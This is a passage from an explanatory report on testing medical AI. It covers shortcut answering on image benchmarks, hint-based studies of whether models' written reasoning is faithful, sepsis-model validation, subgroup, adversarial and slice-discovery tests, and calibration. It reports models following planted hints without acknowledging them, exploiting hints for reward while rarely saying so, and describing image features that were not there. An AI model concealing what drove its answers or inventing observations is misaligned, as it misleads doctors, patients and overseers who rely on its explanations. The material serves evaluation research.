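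Their proposed fix, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean probably removes too much. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would discard about half of the questions that do require the image. It also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. The researchers recommend it only for comparing models with each other. It changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which matters to a hospital choosing between products.

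### Removing, shuffling and swapping

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had already tried a wider set of changes in *The Illusion of Readiness*, which compared six models on six medical benchmarks. Most of their stress tests used *NEJM* questions, named after the journal, which pair a short case description with one or more medical images and offer five options. Some tests used only 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after each change.

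| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, 743 *NEJM* questions | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Image removed, 1,141 *JAMA* questions | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
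| Options shuffled, image present | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| Options shuffled, no image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
| All wrong options replaced, image present | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
| All wrong options replaced, no image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
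| Image swapped, 40 questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 33.2% on *NEJM* even with the images, and the team dropped it from later tests because its outputs were meaningless.

The *JAMA* scores changed little for most models, and the clinicians who profiled the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text. The results for the 175 questions are more concerning, because four models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing on questions that should have been unanswerable. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the safest response but counts as a failure in an accuracy score.

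Replacing the wrong options helps explain the extra points. When Gu and colleagues substituted answers from unrelated questions, the models' accuracy without the image fell to about chance. The original wrong options must therefore have helped the models guess the right one, probably because question writers choose wrong options that resemble it. With the image, the same change made the questions much easier, as one would expect when the wrong options no longer fit the picture.

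The shuffling results are less convincing than the paper suggests. Without the image, GPT-5 scored 5.7 points lower after shuffling, a drop of ten questions out of 175. With the image, it gained eight questions, although shuffling should have made no difference. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to randomness, which could also have caused the drop.

In the last test, the team replaced each image with one that fitted a different option, making a previously wrong answer correct. A model that looked only at the text would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it often used the new image. But it failed far more often than before, and a model that reads scans should not depend on each question coming with its usual image. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

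Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image and then wrote a careful argument based on the mistake.

### Planted hints

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might pick "pneumonia" because of a hint in the question, then justify the answer with a medically correct paragraph about the lungs. An explanation can also be partly faithful if it mentions some of the real causes and omits others.

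Researchers can't tell what caused a model's answer just by reading its written reasoning, so they introduce a cause themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used this method. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on other models. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very likely caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

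In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. Further training that rewarded only correct outcomes raised the rates slightly before they levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

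Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer after being given a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on how many parameters a model used but varied a good deal with the type of hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

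These percentages also depend on how a study measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain some of the difference. One automated judge rated Qwen3.5-27B faithful in 68.3% of cases, while another method rated it faithful in 98.9%. A safety file should therefore not present any single figure as a property of a model.

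Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than researchers do. Many reasoning models write a long working text and then a short answer. In a rougher, keyword-based count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so a doctor who received only that model's final answer would not have learned about the hint.

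Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that they mentioned hints only 20.7% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the others because it includes cases in which the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change the rate. Instructing them to report any hints raised it to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

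In practice, the influence may come from material the model retrieves, such as another doctor's opinion that a hospital assistant finds while searching a patient's file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models identically worded information about a user's preferences on matters such as politics and ethics, either in the user's message or in a simulated search result. When the answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they had adapted to it if it came from the search. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These were not medical questions, but the result suggests that testing a record-searching system with hints in the question could make it look more faithful than it is.

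### Hints and deleted clues in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied similar tests to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points, from between 86% and 92%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases but still followed it.

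The same team also tested whether individual reasoning steps mattered. Each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment. Case descriptions usually contain several clues to the same disease, so a doctor who had relied on four of them might well give the same diagnosis with three. The team also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only about eight questions, and all three models were slightly less accurate overall after the deletions.

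*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves things out and an omission doesn't prove that the written steps played no part. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. The written steps of a long dose calculation may therefore deserve more trust than the reasons given for a diagnosis that the model could produce in one step. But neither point is very reassuring about shortcuts, because a model can use a shortcut without working anything out, and an explanation that omits the shortcut hides what the reader most needs to know.

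### Grading the steps

Another proposal is to grade the reasoning as an examiner would, without testing whether it caused the answer. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, stage by stage. Each model first listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. A fifth category covered other questions about the case. Medical students compared each response with an answer key, and a response earned full credit only if it contained every correct option and no incorrect one.

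Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. Models did best at final diagnosis and worst at differential diagnosis, where they often failed to earn full credit on more than 80% of questions. The 80% figure exaggerates the weakness, because missing one condition is enough to lose full credit. In a regression on accuracy, the two stages were about 21 percentage points apart. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single diagnosis too early, but a list with one condition too many would also have lost full credit. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in normal use.

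To reward even performance, the researchers plotted the five accuracies on a five-pointed chart and measured the area inside:

score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

Here r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78. Rao and colleagues say this score separates the models better than accuracy does, but much of the effect comes from the formula itself. A model with the same accuracy in every category scores the square of that accuracy, so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81, which widens the gap. The models' ranking was almost exactly the same as under plain accuracy. The breakdown by stage is more useful to a hospital, since it shows that these models are weaker at suggesting what else might be wrong.

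A rubric can also give more weight to the steps that matter most for safety. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the most critical ones, such as those on sending a patient to emergency care, a gap that an unweighted average would have hidden.

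Both of these studies grade what a model concludes or recommends. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) grades the argument itself. Medical experts wrote step-by-step solutions to 500 questions, and other experts or a language model then checked how well each model's explanation matched them. The best of 12 models, MedGemma-27B, scored 0.759 out of 1 with the human graders. The automated grades correlated well with the human ones (0.68 to 0.87) when the grading model had the experts' solutions, but hardly at all without them (0.01 to 0.27). A language model is therefore unreliable at judging medical reasoning without an expert solution for comparison. With the solutions, it could finish in under an hour grading that took people about 62 hours.

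Zhou and colleagues found a correct answer with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer with partly sound reasoning, so grading the reasoning adds information that accuracy lacks. But the grades cannot establish that the written reasoning is faithful because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a checklist verifies what a model wrote, not why. The text-only X-ray model could have passed such a check on some questions.

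### Useful answers with doubtful reasons

A patient who gets the right treatment is no worse off if the model's stated reasons were not its real ones. Doctors' explanations don't perfectly reflect their thinking either. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, found that the models it tested gave better responses than clinicians on most measures of quality, with the largest differences in safety and the accuracy of clinical reasoning. The models' responses were much longer, which may have improved their ratings. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. If it cites a blood result and a guideline, a doctor can look up both and judge the argument on its merits.

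This reply is strongest where someone can check the argument and the test cases resemble the real ones. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared models with doctors on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on questions about matching related facts, but on case descriptions even the best model scored up to 25 points below a chief physician. A reader can also check only what the explanation mentions. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ten lay people rated the three models' explanations about equally, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality, so patients who ask a chatbot for advice may be the least able to notice a bad argument.

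### Do newer models do better?

Rao and colleagues found that newer models got more answers right in most model families. Models designed for reasoning scored 0.76 on the study's combined measure, compared with 0.67 for the rest.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In Young's test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1 (89.9% versus 74.8%), and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% versus 56.3%). But *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models reached opposite answers to the same question, their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. Only the older GPT-4o changed its reasoning significantly along with its answer, in a study that also included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

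In the missing-image test, Asadi and colleagues found that some models' newest versions invented pictures more often than earlier versions did. The companies' leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of their models in these tests. Repeating the missing-image test on them would be easy because it requires only questions, not pictures.

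## Which tests of behaviour go beyond average accuracy?

The missing-image test needed no access to a model's internals, because the researchers only changed the input and recorded the answers. Many other tests work this way, and they suit X-ray classifiers and hospital alarms as well as chatbots. They differ mainly in the data on which the tester runs the model. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, use this difference to define levels of evaluation:

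| Level | What the tester runs the model on |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a task for which nobody has tested the model |
| 1 | The training data |
| 2 | Held-out data from the same source |
| 3 | Data from another time, place or device |
| 4 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, without access to its internals |
| 5 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, with full access to its internals |

Held-out accuracy belongs to level 2. Biecek and Samek say that developers rarely go beyond it, although audit teams at financial institutions use level 3 for important credit-scoring models.

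It is easier to end up at Level 0 than it sounds, because using a good model for something new counts. Biecek and Samek cite a study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, in which about 1% of transcripts contained sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% included harmful or violent language. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because Whisper filled their long pauses with made-up statements. Errors this rare hardly affect an average score, even though one invented sentence in a medical record could change a patient's treatment.

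### Testing at another hospital

In external validation, testers run the unchanged model on cases from a site that supplied none of its training data. They have to decide which patients to include, what counts as the disease and how early a prediction must come to be useful. A drop in performance shows that the original figure doesn't apply at the new site, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a shortcut the model learned, sicker patients or a different definition of the disease.

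The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, but early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

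*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for only about 7% of the patients with sepsis.

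Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients doctors are already treating, much as an X-ray model can find collapsed lungs by their chest tubes. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing. The difference matters to hospitals because a warning about a patient who is already on antibiotics is of little use.

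*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version in two emergency departments in Houston. Sensitivity was 41.5% counting any alert during the stay, but 14.7% counting only alerts in the six hours before sepsis. The lower figure is doubtful because the paper gives the number of such alerts as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

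In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the sites still differed:

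| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan has to set its alarm at 14 to catch the same share of cases that MetroHealth catches at 35, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The model can't score these patients reliably. The last row of the table counts them as missed, so at Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% of cases means catching 42% of all cases.

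How testers score a model can matter as much as where they test it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local adjustment, at three Boston-area hospitals. Staff didn't see the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Scored once per patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and produced six false alarms for every real one. When the researchers checked the predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every real one.

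The per-patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Most patients without sepsis also go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Nurses deal with alarms as they come, so the hourly figures are closer to what staff would experience. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon, perhaps because their four health systems had adjusted the model.

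### Scoring subgroups

Testers can also divide the patients of a single hospital by age, sex, scanner or severity of illness and score each group separately. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 test cases, and 50 of these cases come from one particular scanner:

| | Cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other scanners | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| This scanner | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

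The problem barely affects the average because only one case in twenty comes from this scanner. A model that was truly 95% accurate would almost never get 20 out of 50 wrong, so the problem is almost certainly real. Its size is less certain, because with only 50 cases the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 images from this scanner, or about 7,400 in total if the tester collected images at random.

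When a model is scored on many small groups, some groups may score poorly by chance. If a model is 95% accurate in each of 20 groups of 50 people, there is a 54% chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. A moderately poor score in one of many groups therefore doesn't yet prove a weakness, but it is a reason to collect more cases from that group.

Tuttle and colleagues scored the sepsis model by age, using the per-patient method:

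| | Under 34 | 34–69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The overall AUC of 0.86 poorly describes the model's performance on patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is probably higher than theirs because age alone helps to rank an ill old person above a healthy young one, just as knowing a patient's hospital helped with ranking in Zech's pneumonia data. Patients under 34 had the highest AUC, but at the threshold used for everyone, the model missed about two-thirds of their sepsis cases. This group had only 54 cases, so the true sensitivity could be from about 24% to 49%.

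### Changing the input

Subgroup scoring depends on the cases that happen to be in the data. At level 4, testers choose or make cases themselves. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) recommended this in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, an early survey of safety evidence for machine learning. They wrote that test data may include cases chosen to check one property, even if these would be unsuitable for training.

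In the simplest test, the tester changes something that should not affect the model's answer and checks whether the answer changes. The National Academies recommend replacing image backgrounds or randomly altering irrelevant inputs to find shortcuts. Their example is a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If the tester puts snow behind a dog in a photograph and the answer changes to "bear", the new background must have caused the change.

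If a model's answer changes when a dog is cut from a photo of a lawn and pasted onto snow, the model may be responding to the edges left by pasting rather than to the snow. Testers therefore add a control, such as pasting the same dog onto a different lawn. DeGrave's team swapped random patches of X-rays for the same reason.

Testers can do the same with text. Biecek and Samek describe a study that gave GPT-4 pairs of medical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. In 37% of the pairs, the model suggested different diagnoses or treatments. Some of these differences may not be errors, since some diseases are more common in one group and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The stronger evidence of bias is that GPT-4 overestimated how common sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is in Black patients and how common hepatitis B is in Asian patients.

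A model that gave the same answer to every input would pass all tests of this kind, so testers also need to make changes that should alter the answer, such as adding a tumour to a clear scan or removing the pedestrian from a street scene. If the answer stays the same, the model has either ignored the feature or given more weight to something else. Gu's team ran such a test on medical chatbots by swapping the images in exam questions. These tests are harder to build than one that moves a marker in the corner of an X-ray, which anyone can do, because the tester has to know the new correct answer and it takes a radiologist to judge whether an added tumour looks real.

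### Noise, fog and deliberate attacks

Corruption tests add noise, blur or fog to images, or change the lighting, and measure how much accuracy falls. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) that each result applies only to the condition tested. For example, a classifier that copes with noisy images may still fail on foggy ones.

Adversarial tests look for the most damaging small change instead of a typical one. At level 4, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Biecek and Samek compare this to an insurance customer who enters different mileages until the price drops. At level 5, the tester can also use the model's gradients, the same kind of calculation that guides training. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for changes to the pixels that raise the loss. The simplest attack takes a single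 step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and ℓ the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether that pixel should become brighter or darker. ε sets the size of the change. If pixels have 256 brightness levels and ε is 8 levels, a person may not notice any difference. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps.

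RobustBench is a public benchmark for attacks of this kind. A National Academies committee reported in 2025 that even the best models classified little more than 70% of its attacked images correctly. For some models, mathematicians can prove that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the model's answer, but the committee found that these methods don't scale to large networks. Without such a proof, a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one.

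How much resistance to attacks matters for safety depends on the use. Stickers can fool vision systems in the real world, so designers of systems that read road signs have to expect tampering. Tampering with the pixels of a chest X-ray is less likely, and a score of 70% under attack doesn't mean that the model will be wrong on 30% of patients. A model can also pass at level 5 and fail at level 3. For example, a model that relies on a large, bright scanner mark may resist attacks well, because faint changes to the pixels can't erase the mark, but still fail at the next hospital.

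### Testing for one suspected shortcut

Testing for a particular shortcut is difficult if the suspected feature also has medical meaning. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that uses age isn't necessarily at fault. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a method for such cases and tried it on chest X-rays:

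1. Train a network to detect a disease, and add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Vary how strongly the training encourages or discourages age information in those features. The team used 25 settings and trained five models with each.
3. For each of the 125 models, measure how well the features predict age and how much the error rates vary with age.
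4. Check whether the models with more age information also have more uneven error rates. If they do, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the two measures had a weak correlation of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed some patients from the training data so that those with effusion were on average 11 years older than the rest. The correlation rose to 0.67 and error rates became much more uneven, but the average AUC rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90. When the researchers balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant and the AUC stayed at 0.88.

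A model's ability to predict a patient's age is not enough to show that it misuses that information. Among models that predicted age about equally well, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, compared with 47% after training on skewed data.

The method can also suggest that a shortcut is not to blame. In a model for skin diseases, performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing the amount of age information made no significant difference. Brown and colleagues conclude that the variation probably has another cause, such as poor labels or acne looking different in older patients. That conclusion is open to doubt because the correlation for acne was 0.18, not much lower than the 0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

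The test requires a record of each patient's age and the ability to retrain the model many times, which a hospital that buys a finished product doesn't have. It also can't measure how much harm a shortcut does. More recent work, such as *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines several methods of detecting shortcuts.

### Finding failures nobody suspected

All of these tests find only weaknesses that someone thought to look for, or that happen to show up at the chosen site. Brown's team had to suspect age before they could test for it. Researchers have tried to remove this limit with slice discovery, in which a program searches the test data for groups of cases, called slices, on which the model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a failing slice S as one that satisfies

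E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

The average loss within the slice must exceed the overall average by more than a chosen amount, ε. The cases in the slice should also be as similar to each other as possible. Otherwise, the program could return a list of all the model's errors without showing what they have in common.

If the records include details such as age and scanner, the program can check every combination of them. *CASPER* (2026), which compares such techniques, notes that this can produce a very large number of groups, so developers have to prune them. With 20 yes-or-no details, 9,120 groups can be defined by three details each, and some will score badly by chance. Without such records, most programs look for clusters in the numbers a network uses internally to represent each image.

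Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared six methods on four datasets with known failures. In Waterbirds, for example, most training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the groups at risk are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. To score a method, the researchers took the discovered slice that best matched each known group and calculated the share of the slice's ten most typical cases that belonged to that group. A score of 1 means all ten did.

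| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE, the researchers' own method, works only on networks that first predict features people have named, such as "dark skin", and then use only those features to choose a label. The table shows results for these networks. CB-SLICE finds the features that most affect the wrong answers, groups errors that follow a similar pattern and lists the features that characterise each group. On ordinary networks, where only the other five methods work, the best score on each dataset was between 0.53 and 0.75.

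These scores overstate how useful the methods would be in practice. The researchers already knew the failing groups, so they could pick out the slice that matched best. A hospital wouldn't know the groups and would have to inspect every slice, including the meaningless ones. For Waterbirds, CB-SLICE's list of named features also included the background, and someone who thinks to list the background is already close to suspecting it. CB-SLICE couldn't have named the scanner mark as the cause in the Hospital A example if nobody had listed it. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete and accurate list.

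The method did find some failures that the researchers hadn't planted. In the digit dataset, the model regularly read a "3" on the right as a "2". In Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, and the errors in one slice came largely from misjudging the bird's size. These discoveries are useful, but the researchers could judge them only by eye because they had no known answer to compare them with, so it is unclear how many unknown failures the method missed. *VISLIX* (2025) adds that many of these methods are better suited to models that classify a whole image than to models that locate objects within one, as a car must do to avoid pedestrians.

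### Stating what an audit has left out

Since no test covers everything, Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state what they have and haven't tested. They list 44 requirements for audits of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. An audit must begin with a specific claim, for example that a classifier stays at least 90% accurate when its images contain a stated amount of noise. Auditors must then list the failures and conditions they considered and justify whatever they left out. The test data should cover the relevant subgroups and rare cases, and auditors should use several kinds of test if one is not enough. They should also check whether the model relies on shortcuts, and repeat the assessment when the model, its users or its data change.

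Such a claim for the first Epic model would have had to specify how to identify sepsis and when it begins, the two points on which Epic and the Michigan researchers differed. Hospitals could then have seen that the reported AUC did not measure what they needed.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 of the requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The respondents added a 44th requirement, which covers outside components such as another company's model or data. The survey gives the requirements only modest support, because about 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied, and agreeing with a requirement is easier than paying for the work it involves. Nobody has yet evaluated the full set in a real audit.

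## How can a model's doubt about its own answers be tested?

A model will sometimes be wrong in use, however many stress tests it passes. Most models give a confidence with each answer, and a system can act more carefully when that confidence is low. The National Academies give the example of a car whose cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down, move closer, turn up its headlights at night, and keep well away if the object is unfamiliar and might move. Similarly, a hospital system can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist. These precautions help only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong, which held-out accuracy does not measure.

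### Leaving the doubtful cases to a person

Suppose two models are each right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and a hospital sends the scans with the lowest confidence scores to a doctor. The table shows how many errors remain among the scans each model still handles.

| Scans the model handles | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| The 900 most confident | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) |
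| The 800 most confident | 4 (0.5%) | 40 (5%) |

Most of model A's errors are among its least confident answers, so the 200 scans the hospital hands over include 46 of the 50 that the model got wrong. Model B's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so choosing the 200 scans by confidence is no better than choosing them at random.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes how to turn such figures into a curve. For every confidence threshold, the tester calculates the coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and the risk (the error rate among those answers), then plots risk against coverage. The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. But the area also includes thresholds that no hospital would choose, so the risk at a fixed coverage, such as 80% or 90%, is more useful for a safety decision. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability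 in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting the risk when the model answers fewer than 50 cases. Even if the model made no errors in 50 answers, its true error rate could still be about 6%.

A Dutch study tried this approach on breast cancer screening. The model estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. If the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers applied this rule to 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). The method found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women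 per 1,000 examinations, which Healthcare in Europe describes as similar to the rates for two radiologists. The data included only 366 cancers, so a small rise in missed cancers could have gone unnoticed. One of the researchers said the next step should ideally be a prospective trial, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study.

### Whether the percentages are right

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. A car's planning software also needs the values to be accurate when it weighs a possible collision against a needless stop. A model is calibrated if its answers at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and so on. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and 950 are right, it makes 50 errors, but planning software that relies on its confidence values would allow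 for only 10.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n answers into B groups, or bins, by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (|B_b| / n) · |acc(B_b) − conf(B_b)|

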